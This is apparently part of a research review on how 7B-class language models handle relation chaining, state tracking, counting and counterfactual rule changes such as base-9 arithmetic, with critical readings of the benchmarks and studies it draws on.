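Mohsenvand's results come closest to separating errors in reading relations from errors in combining them for a 7B model. Given the list of relations behind each story, the added layer solved every story with five to ten relations and missed only nine shorter ones, in which the benchmark's own rules lead to two different answers. The layer therefore combines relations almost perfectly when they are correct. Working from the text, the same approach solved 64.6% of stories, so about a third fail because the relations are extracted incorrectly. The model alone solved 33.3%, so it loses roughly another third by combining relations incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues' logic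 program also solves only about two thirds of stories with either Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o, so some of the reading errors probably come from stories that state a relation unclearly or wrongly. Neither experiment distinguishes misread relations from reversed ones.

Errors in combining relations are easiest to see in chains of two plain facts, where the model has no one to lose track of. Gemma 3 27B made no mistakes on the 330 unambiguous questions of this kind in the study by Jwa and colleagues. Khalid and colleagues' shortest problems also make these errors easy to see, since they need only one look-up in a table that the prompt supplies. Errors from losing track of people appear in Khalid and colleagues' count of paths missing from the written working. They also appear in the Alice problem, where the controls rule out the arithmetic, so the likely cause is failing to count Alice among her brother's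 sisters.

There is less evidence on reversed direction. Zhang and colleagues list flipped relations among the common extraction errors, but they studied larger models. The ReCogLab generator has a setting that rewrites "A is larger than B" as "B is smaller than A", which changes only the sentence's direction. Testers could also ask each CLUTRR question both ways. A model that calls Ann the grandmother of Dina, and then calls Dina the grandmother of Ann, has combined the relations correctly but failed to track their direction.

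## Theory and tests of tracking changing values

A chess position or a bank balance changes as the text goes on, unlike the facts in a chain of family relations, so a model has to apply every update so far to answer a question about it. The carry in a long addition also changes this way. Theorists have worked out which kinds of update a given model design can follow through a text of any length, but 7B-class models make errors on texts far too short for these theoretical limits to explain.

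### Four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels and introduces StateBench, a benchmark that tests each one. In a program, the levels correspond to setting a value once (x = 4), overwriting it later (x = 2), updating it from itself (x = x + 3) and swapping it with another value.

Suppose a = 3, b = 8 and c = 5 at the start, and values wrap around to 0 after 9, so 8 + 5 gives 3. The table shows the same short story at each level.

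| Level | Name in the paper | Lines that follow | Final a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | r-trivial | a = 3, b = 8, b = 8, c = 5 | 3, 8, 5 |
| Overwritten | aperiodic | a = 8, b = 3, b = 5, c = 3 | 8, 5, 3 |
| Updated from itself | soluble | a = a + 5, b = b + 5, b = b + 2, c = c + 8 | 8, 5, 3 |
| Swapped | general finite | swap a and b, swap b and c | 8, 5, 3 |

In the set-once version, every line about b gives 8, so a reader can use any of them. In the overwritten version, only the last line about b counts, and it gives 5. In the self-updating version, b starts at 8, becomes 13, which wraps round to 3, and then becomes 5. The two additions could come in either order. In the swapped version, b gets 3 from a and then 5 from c. The order matters here, because swapping b with c first and then a with b would leave b at 3. The reader also has to follow a and c, since b gets their values.

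The researchers build StateBench the same way. They write a problem with swaps and some overwriting, then rewrite it into the three easier versions. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same positions for the updates, so a difference in score reflects the kind of update. The versions also differ in how long an error lasts. In the typical overwritten problem, changing a value midway could affect the final answer at only 8% of the steps, because the next write erases it, compared with 75% in the typical swap problem.

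### What the theory proves about transformers

Most 7B-class models are transformers, in which attention gives each token a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. The proofs concern whether one transformer with fixed parameters can answer correctly for texts of any length in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. They assume a fixed number of variables and possible values. The result depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the model keeps for each internal number.

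| Level | Same number of bits at every length | Bits increase slowly with length |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | yes | yes |
| Overwritten | some problems at most | yes |
| Updated from itself | no | yes |
| Swapped, five or more items | no | no, if a conjecture about circuits is true |

The last column applies to an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the rest. Nobody knows whether ordinary attention with the same precision can handle every problem in the middle two rows.

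The proofs build a mechanism for each level. For a value set once, attention only has to detect whether something occurs anywhere in the text. Finding the last of many lines about b is harder. The construction gives each line a small bonus that increases with its position, and attention selects the line with the highest total. The model therefore needs more bits for longer texts, because it has to tell more positions apart.

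When a variable is updated from its own value, the construction can add all the changes together instead of working step by step. Suppose values wrap round to 0 after 6, and x starts at 4 and receives +3, +5 and +3. Attention counts two 3s and one 5, and later layers compute 4 + 6 + 5 = 15, which wraps round to 1. Adding in sequence gives 0, then 5, then 1, the same result. A fixed number of layers is enough because the order of the additions doesn't matter.

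Swaps allow this shortcut only in small cases. Any shuffle of up to four items can be broken down into wrap-around additions of this kind, but this is not true for five or more. The proof that transformers fail here depends on a conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can imitate a transformer if its gates can count. Tracking five shuffled items is as hard as any problem that circuits can solve when their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists expect the second kind of circuit to be more powerful (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but no one has proved it.

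Some newer models replace some attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a table of numbers and update it at each token. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) introduced a counterpart to Olmo 3 7B with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The theory is more favourable to this design because its recurrent layers can in principle follow all four kinds of update at any length, even with a fixed number of bits, provided that an update can reverse the sign of part of the table.

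### Why errors on short texts need another explanation

A proof that no transformer can track values correctly at every text length does not rule out one that handles eight updates, or eight thousand. The assumptions about precision also matter less at ordinary lengths. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, enough to give every token in a 64,000-token text its own number, so a fixed number of bits is hardly a restriction there. A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them.

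Small models nevertheless fail after one or two updates. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on 50 stories with up to ten updates each. In one task, three people, one with an apple, one with a banana and one with nothing, swap what they hold. In another, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off regardless of their earlier state, so this task involves overwriting.

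| Task | Prompt | 0 updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | answer only | 100% | 50% | 44% | 32% | 36% |
| Hands | chain of thought | 100% | 66% | 36% | 42% | 34% |
| Lights | answer only | 100% | 96% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| Lights | chain of thought | 100% | 90% | 78% | 64% | 52% |

Guessing scores about 33% on hands and 50% on lights. The perfect scores without updates show that the model understood the setting, but after two or three swaps its accuracy was close to chance. The theory cannot explain this drop, because a transformer can in principle handle shuffles of three items, which belong to the third level, and no length limit applies to two swaps. Overwriting was easier than swapping, which matches the theory's order of difficulty.

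### StateBench results for Olmo 3 7B and frontier models

StateBench problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and from 8 to 64,000 assignments. By the argument above, the swap problems with two or four variables are no harder in theory than self-updates. Each problem comes in six text formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions, people moving between rooms, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. The open-weight models chose between five possible final states, so guessing scores 20%. The frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna) had to write out the final state.

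| Level | Olmo 3 7B and its hybrid counterpart | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Set once | good | strong |
| Overwritten | about 90%, falling with length, most clearly past 8,000 tokens | strong |
| Updated from itself | no robust solution | at chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Swapped | at chance at every length | at chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The two 7B models were trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens in their main training and up to 64,000 in a later stage. The swap results are the most informative, because these models did no better than guessing even on the shortest problems, which had about eight assignments. The frontier models failed only on texts with several hundred assignments or more. The tests used different answer formats, so they do not measure the exact gap between the two groups, but the gap is far too large for the format to explain.

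The 7B scores also overstate typical performance, because the researchers report each model's best result over the six formats. All the models did better with magic numbers than with spreadsheet cells, though the problems were otherwise identical. On set-once problems, the 275-million-parameter models scored almost perfectly in the magic-number format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format.

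The researchers also trained models of that small size from scratch on StateBench problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000. The results agree with the theory about what transformers cannot do. Transformers never fully learned the swap problems, even at the training lengths, while models with recurrent layers did. These models also handled the other three levels almost perfectly at every length.

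The theory is a poorer guide to what models will learn. In texts of any length, a transformer can in principle track values that are set once, but trained transformers failed either just past the training length or at about ten times that length, depending on how they encoded position. Recurrent layers that can reverse signs should be able to track swaps in texts of any length, but they also failed at about ten times the training length. Olmo Hybrid 7B has such layers and still did no better than guessing on swaps. On short texts, what a 7B model has learned therefore seems to matter more than the limits of its architecture.

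### Objects moved between boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for the method that models use. Their texts place objects in seven boxes, then add, remove and move objects, and the model completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They studied Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, none of which is a 7B-class model. Most of their results concern CodeLlama 13B.

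The models had to list the objects in a box, and an answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right ones. With two solved examples in the prompt, CodeLlama 13B got 16.1% right after one operation on the box and 6.9% after seven. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 91.3% to 57.3% over the same range. CodeLlama often failed to say that an empty box contained nothing, which explains many of its errors.

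Using activation probes, the researchers found no sign that the models keep an updated record of what is in every box as they read. At the end of the prompt, the probes recovered the contents of the box being asked about with almost 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But they identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time. The models seem to gather the relevant objects all at once when they reach the question.

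This method suits the task because each operation names the object it affects. An object's location is therefore a value that later operations overwrite, and the last line that mentions the object determines it. But the researchers found that the model handles removal crudely, marking the removed object with an internal tag that makes it less likely in any answer, whichever box the text names. Ordinary test items cannot reveal this because each object occurs only once, so suppressing it everywhere gives the right answer.

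Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of failure from this and wrote 300 items for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out of their answers.

| Item | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes the hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

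The pill item is the fairest test. The hat item involves removing a hat from a box that never held it, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the writer named the wrong box. Erasing the tag inside CodeLlama restored the missing object in 66% of the hat failures and 73% of the pill failures, which is good evidence that the tag causes these failures. It restored the object in only 24% of the peach failures, probably because that item also depends on the order of events. It is not known whether 7B-class models remove objects in the same way, but the pill item would be easy to run on them.

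### What written working changes

In theory, writing out intermediate steps removes this obstacle, because each pass only has to apply one more update to values already in the text. Rezaee and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can solve inherently sequential problems if it can write an unlimited number of steps.

The clearest evidence at 7B size comes from *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026), which compared Olmo 3 7B with its hybrid counterpart. It tested the Instruct and Think versions of each, and only the Think models could write out their working, up to 4,000 tokens. Following *Olmo Hybrid*, it separated recall, or finding one item in a long list, from state tracking. Most of its tasks combine the two. For example, variables hold positions in a list, the text swaps the variables' values, and the model has to look up the item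 at one variable's final position.

In a task about colliding particles, two particles exchange speeds whenever they meet. The Instruct models scored 27% to 40% with four options, while both Think models were nearly perfect on small problems. With 32 particles and 32 collisions, the hybrid Think model scored 94% and the transformer 49%. With 64 of each, the hybrid scored 75%, while the transformer increasingly ran out of tokens before answering. The transformer did better in a task where each line defines a new variable from earlier ones and no value changes afterward. With 32 variables and 32 layers of definitions, it scored 56% and the hybrid 30%.

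This fits the idea that recurrent layers help with changing values and attention helps with looking things up, but the evidence is weak. The two Think models did equally well on the list task, which also consists of swaps, falling from nearly perfect at 4 variables and 4 swaps to chance at 64 of each. Rawat and colleagues call the collisions more strictly sequential, but exchanging two speeds is the same operation as exchanging two variables. If the program picks the pairs at random, 32 collisions among 32 particles involve each particle only twice on average, so the relevant chain of exchanges is short. The hybrid Think model's name also suggests that it received only the first stage of reasoning training, in which case the two models are not fully matched.

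Their guessing baseline for the list task should be 50%, because the answer is always 0 or 1 and a model can ignore the impossible options 2 and 3 that the example prompt also offers. The transformer Instruct model's 43% to 53% is therefore no evidence of skill, and the hybrid's 32% to 43% is below that baseline.

Chain of thought helps only if the model writes down the intermediate values. The solved example that Rezaee and colleagues gave for the hands task gives the final answer with no steps, and Llama 3 8B's replies hardly got longer as the number of swaps increased. Its poor results with chain of thought therefore show little about what step-by-step tracking could achieve. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) shows that Transformers trained on records of Python sessions, in which code shuffles variables and sometimes prints them, became less accurate as the printed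 values got further apart.

### Counting identical items

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found a task where writing out the steps does not help. They gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were, one length at a time. Counting repeats the self-updating line x = x + 1 once per item. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it stops being right more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

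| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | – |
| Ministral 8B (December 2025) | 21 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | at least 25 |

The last figure is a minimum because the model reached its output limit before it lost count. Repeated runs of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so Qwen3-8B showed no measurable gain from reasoning. Changing the counted symbol or the separator can shift a capacity severalfold, so the general size of the numbers matters more than their exact values.

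Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. In a second test, models tracked four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow more swaps, typically by a factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to whether a model has something to refer back to. After a swap, it can write "the key is now in the red box" and look for the next swap in the text, but in a row of identical "a"s, nothing marks which item comes 31st. Two larger models could not copy such rows exactly beyond a few hundred items, which supports this explanation.

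In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the study, Dai and Fan took the counting limit as a sign that models cannot reliably carry out simple learned rules. The current version is more cautious, which is justified because one model that lost count at 89 items followed a chain of about 300 links, each pointing to the next word. A low counting capacity therefore does not reliably predict how many steps a model can follow when each step has a name.

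## The same task under usual and changed rules

A model that adds correctly in base 10 may have a general method of adding, or one that works only in base 10. Base-10 scores don't show which. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) proposed testing models on the same task with one rule changed and comparing the two scores.

### One task in two worlds

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output under a "world" w, meaning the conditions that the task takes for granted. In addition, x might be 27 + 36 and w the number base. The right output depends on both:

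- In base 10, 7 + 6 is 13, so write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, and the answer is 63.
- In base 9, 7 + 6 makes one nine with four left over, so write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 is 6, and the answer is 64.

A model that answers 63 to the base-9 sum has added in base 10 as usual. One that answers 54 has grouped by nines but dropped the carry. Wu and colleagues left out sums like 12 + 34, which equals 46 in both bases and so can't show which base a model used.

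The prompt has one part that describes the task and the input and another that describes the world. The model's answer h is roughly the most probable reply to the two together:

h(f, w, x) = argmax over y of P(y | prompt for f and x, prompt for w)

The default world is the one that most text assumes. A counterfactual world is any world that differs from it, even one familiar to the model.

Each task also has a comprehension check. For arithmetic, the model must give the next number. The number after 18, for example, is 19 in base 10 and 20 in base 9. Wu and colleagues tested 200 numbers in each base, 100 ending in the base's highest digit and 100 ending in 0. A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would still get the numbers ending in 0 right, so a score of 50% does not show that the model understood the base.

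### Results for the large models of 2023

Wu and colleagues tested four closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. Each model got 1,000 two-digit sums per base at temperature 0, once with a plain prompt and once with the words "Let's think step by step". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Base 10 | Base 8 | Base 16 | Base 9 | Base 11 |
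|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sums, plain prompt | 100.0 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 23.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4 | Sums, step by step | 98.2 | 60.2 | 74.0 | 38.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4 | Comprehension check | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sums, plain prompt | 100.0 | 8.3 | 17.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sums, step by step | 99.0 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Comprehension check | 100.0 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 56.0 |
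| Claude 1.3 | Sums, plain prompt | 99.8 | 22.3 | 32.4 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Claude 1.3 | Sums, step by step | 98.7 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | Comprehension check | 100.0 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 41.0 |
| PaLM 2 | Sums, plain prompt | 98.7 | 6.4 | 23.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| PaLM 2 | Sums, step by step | 82.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| PaLM 2 | Comprehension check | 100.0 | 51.5 | 93.5 | 53.5 | 72.0 |

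GPT-4 is the only model here that passed the check in every base, yet it scored about 60 points lower in base 9 than in base 10. Claude and PaLM 2 scored about 50% on the base-9 check, as a model counting in base 10 would. Wu and colleagues argue that a fall from near-perfect to near-zero points to skills tied to the usual rules, even when the check score is low. But a model that ignored the instruction and added perfectly in base 10 would show the largest possible fall, from 100% to zero.

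The other ten tasks include chess with the knights and bishops swapped, tunes in unusual keys, and a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In the Python task, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of test cases under the normal rules and 24.8% under the changed one, although it passed 90.9% of the simpler checks.

In the logic task, the model judges whether a conclusion follows from several premises. One of the researchers rewrote 81 problems so that the premises contradict common sense, for example by replacing "dogs" with "headphones". The prompt included an instruction not to use world knowledge. When the models reasoned step by step, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% for GPT-4, from 88.9% to 74.1% for PaLM 2 and from 65.4% to 42.0% for GPT-3.5.

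The researchers' choice of problems widens the gap. They chose problems whose premises GPT-4 had judged true and whose conclusion it had judged true or false in line with the correct answer. A model could therefore often answer the original versions correctly by ignoring the premises and judging whether the conclusion is true in real life. This shortcut fails on the rewritten versions, so the original scores overstate skill in deduction, but 82.7% on the rewritten versions is still good. Wu and colleagues point out that even this score may be a little high, because a model could turn "headphones" back into "dogs" and solve the familiar problem.

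### From a gap to "recitation"

We can conclude from a gap between the scores that a model is reciting only if we assume that the two conditions are equally hard and that the model has understood the new rule. A model using a general method should then score the same in both, so any loss must come from skills that work only under the usual rule.

The weaker assumption is that the usual and changed versions of a task are equally difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Their base-9 items also all involve a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 have none. The difference in carries hardly matters, because GPT-4 got nearly every base-10 sum right with or without them.

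The method that models choose makes a bigger difference. According to *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024), when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work step by step without examples, they tend to convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert back. For 27 + 36 in base 9, they would work out 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 3 × 9 + 6 = 33, add them to get 58, and divide 58 by 9 to get 6 with remainder 4. Adding column by column takes only three small steps. Converting uses general arithmetic, not recitation, but it gives more chances for error. This may also be why GPT-4 did worse in base 8 when it worked step by step.

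Worked examples are a good control for this because they show the model a short method. One example raised GPT-4's score in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9 it needed more, scoring 67.0% with two examples, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. The base 9 gap shrank from about 60 points to under 12, so most of it came from GPT-4 not finding a reliable method unaided, though Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remains. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* supports this, since the same kinds of model scored much higher when given a list of addition facts they had worked out from 900 examples.

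Changed rules are also rarer in training text. Adding in base 8 is almost as hard as adding in base 9, but programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9, so comparing the two separates rarity from difficulty. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. I find this the strongest evidence in the paper that familiarity matters. It doesn't show that GPT-4 recalls whole answers in base 8, since people also make fewer mistakes with a method they have practised. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would cope with a new base if they had enough time, but they tested no people.

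The comprehension check only partly rules out ignored instructions. GPT-4 scored 90% in base 9, so it got at least 80 of the 100 numbers that need a carry right, but a model can know that 20 follows 18 in base 9 and still add in base 10. Sorting the wrong answers is a better way to tell whether a model ignored the new rule. If most wrong answers to base-9 sums are the base-10 answers, the model is falling back on the old rule, and if most are numbers like 54, it is applying the new rule badly.

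Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on longer sums. From two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They take the slower fall in base 10 as a sign of memorisation, but accuracy would also fall more slowly if GPT-4 made fewer errors per column in base 10. If errors were independent, doubling the number of digits would square the accuracy. The base-9 figures fit this almost exactly, since the square of 38.6% is 14.9%, but accuracy in bases 8, 11 and 16 fell faster than independent errors would predict.

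A model can have some general skill even when its accuracy drops sharply under the changed rule. The base-10 answer is always wrong on these items and a random guess is almost never right, so GPT-4 must have applied the new rule to get 38.6% of them right. Wu and colleagues agree that the choice in their title between reasoning and reciting is not strict. On most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones.

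### Arithmetic with redefined rules on Qwen2.5-7B

None of these results come from a 7B-class model. Wu and colleagues tried open-weight models but dropped them because many replies were too disorderly to score. No one seems to have published a repeat of all eleven tasks, with their checks, on newer small models, but other papers have used parts of the design. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs base-10 sums with sums in bases such as 8, 9, 11 and 16. Liu and colleagues, in their study of repeated attempts, used the same design in base 7 and base 10, and their base-7 prompt states the carry rule.

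The closest substitute is *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), which takes single calculations from GSM8K solutions and changes the rules in nine ways. Some changes are simple, such as adding 5 to every result or making "+" mean multiplication. Others take several steps, such as reversing the digits of each number, calculating, and reversing the digits of the result. One version of the test gives the model only solved examples, so it has to infer the rule, while the other also states the rule. The researchers ran five sets of 405 problems with greedy decoding and asked the models for step-by-step working.

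| What the prompt contains | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no examples | 19.0% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| No rule, 8 examples | 29.1% | 40.8% | 73.3% |
| No rule, 512 examples | 38.7% | 51.1% | 87.2% |
| Stated rule, no examples | 63.5% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Stated rule, 512 examples | 72.2% | 81.8% | 96.4% |

The first row reflects ordinary arithmetic, not skill with new rules. A model with no hint of a change does ordinary arithmetic, and Qwen2.5-7B did it almost without error on these short calculations. In about 20% of the problems, the changed rule gives the same answer as the ordinary one. For instance, if the digits 1 and 2 trade places, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, the ordinary answer.

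Part of Qwen2.5-7B's 63.5% accuracy with a stated rule therefore comes from problems where the rule makes no difference. The model got at least 54% of the other problems right. So a small model can follow a rule that contradicts its training, and it does so far better from one sentence of explanation than from 512 examples.

Some of its errors may also come from the instructions. Every prompt includes the instruction to answer "using decimal numbers only", which seems to conflict with the change that requires the result in another base. It is also unclear whether two digits that "were exchanged" should be swapped in the result too. In a sample prompt where 1 and 7 trade places, the researchers give 10 × 3 as 210, which is 70 × 3, but by their own definition it should be 270. GPT-5 still missed 16.3% of the problems with a stated rule and gained 12.7 points from examples, as one would expect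 if the rules were unclear. A comprehension check would have helped separate errors caused by unclear rules from those caused by weak reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues sorted the 72-billion-parameter model's errors and found that, with more examples, it gave the ordinary answer less often and made more failed attempts at the new rule. When the rule reversed or swapped digits, the model still gave many ordinary answers after 512 examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report only how often it gave the ordinary answer, which fell at first and then rose as the prompt grew longer.

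Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra training in mathematics, did worse than the general model when it had to infer the rule. With 64 examples it scored 20.4%, about what a model would get by doing ordinary arithmetic throughout, while the general model scored 34.7%. These scores suggest that mathematical training made the model less responsive to examples that contradict ordinary arithmetic, which is a narrower finding than the researchers' conclusion that such training damages general reasoning. The scores don't include this model's results with a stated rule.

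Fine-tuning did not teach Qwen2.5-7B a general ability to infer rules. After training on all nine changes, it improved by up to 60.6 points on the training problems, but on new problems it got worse at some changes, including a drop of 21.4 points on swapped digits. The exception was the rule that flips the sign of every result, where it gained 55.1 points on new problems. The training problems may have had too little variety to teach a general skill, because they all came from one random seed, which also sets details such as the constant to add.

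### Training small models on false arithmetic

Even an odd prompt may resemble something in the training text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, avoided this problem by training models on arithmetic that is false everywhere. In one set of rules, a + b means a + b + 3, so 4 + 6 = 13. Subtraction changes to match, so a − b means a − b − 3 and 13 − 6 = 4. Other sets multiply every product by a constant.

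The researchers fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3, on about 3,000 such expressions. They then asked the models word problems, such as how many cows a farmer has after starting with 4 and buying 6. The training data contained no word problems, and the prompt asked for direct answers so that the models could not write out "4 + 6 =" and continue from there. A model that solves word problems by matching them to stored ones should still answer 10, while a model that turns the story into an addition and applies its current rule for addition should answer 13.

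The models mostly gave the new answers. Chen and colleagues also tried false digits, in which 1 stands for 2, 2 for 3 and so on, so that the true statement 22 × 3 = 66 becomes 33 × 4 = 77. After training on these rules, the models got over 90% of new bare expressions right and generally over 80% of word problems. In the study by Yan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B got almost no sums right when a prompt told it that digits had swapped meanings. The two tests differ in detail, but the results suggest that small models can do arithmetic with new symbols much more easily after training than when they are only told about them in a prompt.

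A simpler explanation for the digit results might be that the model translates each digit of the story into its new form without working out which operation the story needs. Changing the operations controls for this, since adding 3 is right only if the story calls for addition. For these simple rules, though, a model could still work out the usual answer and adjust it at the end. This is less plausible for a rule such as a + b = a² + b. Llama 3.1 8B also learned that rule, but it scored 20 points lower on word problems than on bare expressions, and Llama 3.2 3B scored 62 points lower.

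The word problems used numbers from the same range as the training expressions, so the models may have seen many of the same number pairs in training. The new rule carried over from bare expressions to a few simple story patterns, but not necessarily to new numbers. Vision models showed a similar transfer to pictures of expressions. Qwen2-VL-7B got 91.5% of these right under the false rules, compared with 96.0% under ordinary arithmetic before the training.

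Transfer to word problems also depends on which layers are trained. When the researchers kept the later layers of a 4-billion-parameter Phi-3 model fixed during training, it still learned the false expressions, but its accuracy on word problems fell sharply. A model can therefore learn a new rule for bare expressions without applying it to word problems.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models first reduce a story to an abstract problem and then reason about it. Their results support this for one-step stories and are evidence against the idea that 7B-class models only match such stories to remembered ones. The results don't show whether a model will follow a new rule that appears only in its prompt.

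### Stated premises against stored facts

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, illustrate the problem with the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the stored fact that Paris is in France but still use the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. In their main tests, the model instead has to judge whether one event causes another, given a premise that may or may not fit the facts.

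| Premise | Example | Question | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a known link | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds a link | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts a known link | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | near 50% |
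| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | high |

The answers are yes or no, so guessing scores 50%. The figures are for models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score to about 90% on cases with added links but helped little on cases with contradictions. Llama 3.1 8B showed similar trends, except that fine-tuning made it less accurate when the premise was irrelevant.

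Yamin and colleagues conclude that models tend to fall back on stored facts. Other explanations are possible, because the prompt for direct answers also invites the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". A reader who accepts that rain makes deserts expand might still say that heavy rain harms cacti. The chains of events came from prompting for a plausible next event, so some links in the answer key may be doubtful too. Asking only whether rain makes deserts expand in this scenario would show whether the model had accepted the premise.

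The Paris question is a flawed test because a model can answer it by repeating the last country in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues trained very small transformers from scratch on invented facts, then fine-tuned them on changed facts, and found that the models learned to repeat the item named in the premise. The models did well on questions like the one about Paris, but badly when the premise made no difference, such as when asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if New York belonged to Canada. Any test of this kind therefore needs control questions with irrelevant premises. When the researchers mixed changed facts into the training from the start, the same small models reached nearly 100% on every kind of question, so the failure came from their training, not their design.

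### Two conventions for the same syllogism

The usual rule is not always obvious. The argument "All hairy animals are mammals, and all unicorns are hairy animals, so some unicorns are mammals" is valid in traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle and where "all unicorns" implies that there are unicorns. It is invalid in modern logic, where "all unicorns are hairy animals" can be true when no unicorns exist, but "some unicorns are mammals" cannot. Of the 24 forms of two-premise argument that are valid in traditional logic, only 15 are valid in modern logic.

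In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the other nine forms to test which convention a model follows. They filled all 24 forms with 100 sets of terms whose subject exists and 100 whose subject doesn't, in English and Chinese, for 9,600 arguments. The traditional score is the share of arguments that the model calls valid. The modern score counts it as correct to accept the 15 forms and reject the nine. The table gives the English results for Qwen3-8B, with and without an added question in the prompt about whether the terms are empty.

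| Qwen3-8B mode and prompt | Real subject, traditional | Real subject, modern | Empty subject, traditional | Empty subject, modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, plain | 88.4% | 66.3% | 91.5% | 66.3% |
| Non-thinking, with question | 85.5% | 69.6% | 86.7% | 64.6% |
| Thinking, plain | 75.4% | 87.1% | 74.0% | 88.5% |
| Thinking, with question | 64.8% | 97.7% | 65.3% | 97.2% |
| Always answers "valid" | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% |
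| Follows modern logic exactly | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |

The two scores are not independent. Modern logic requires a low traditional score, so the low score in thinking mode is not a failure. Zang and colleagues describe non-thinking Qwen3-8B as following traditional logic, but its scores are also close to those of a model that calls everything valid. The set contains no argument that both conventions reject, so it can't separate traditional logic from a bias towards answering "valid". The thinking results are much clearer, since with the added question and a real subject, Qwen3-8B accepted all the arguments in the 15 forms and rejected 93.8% of those in the other nine.

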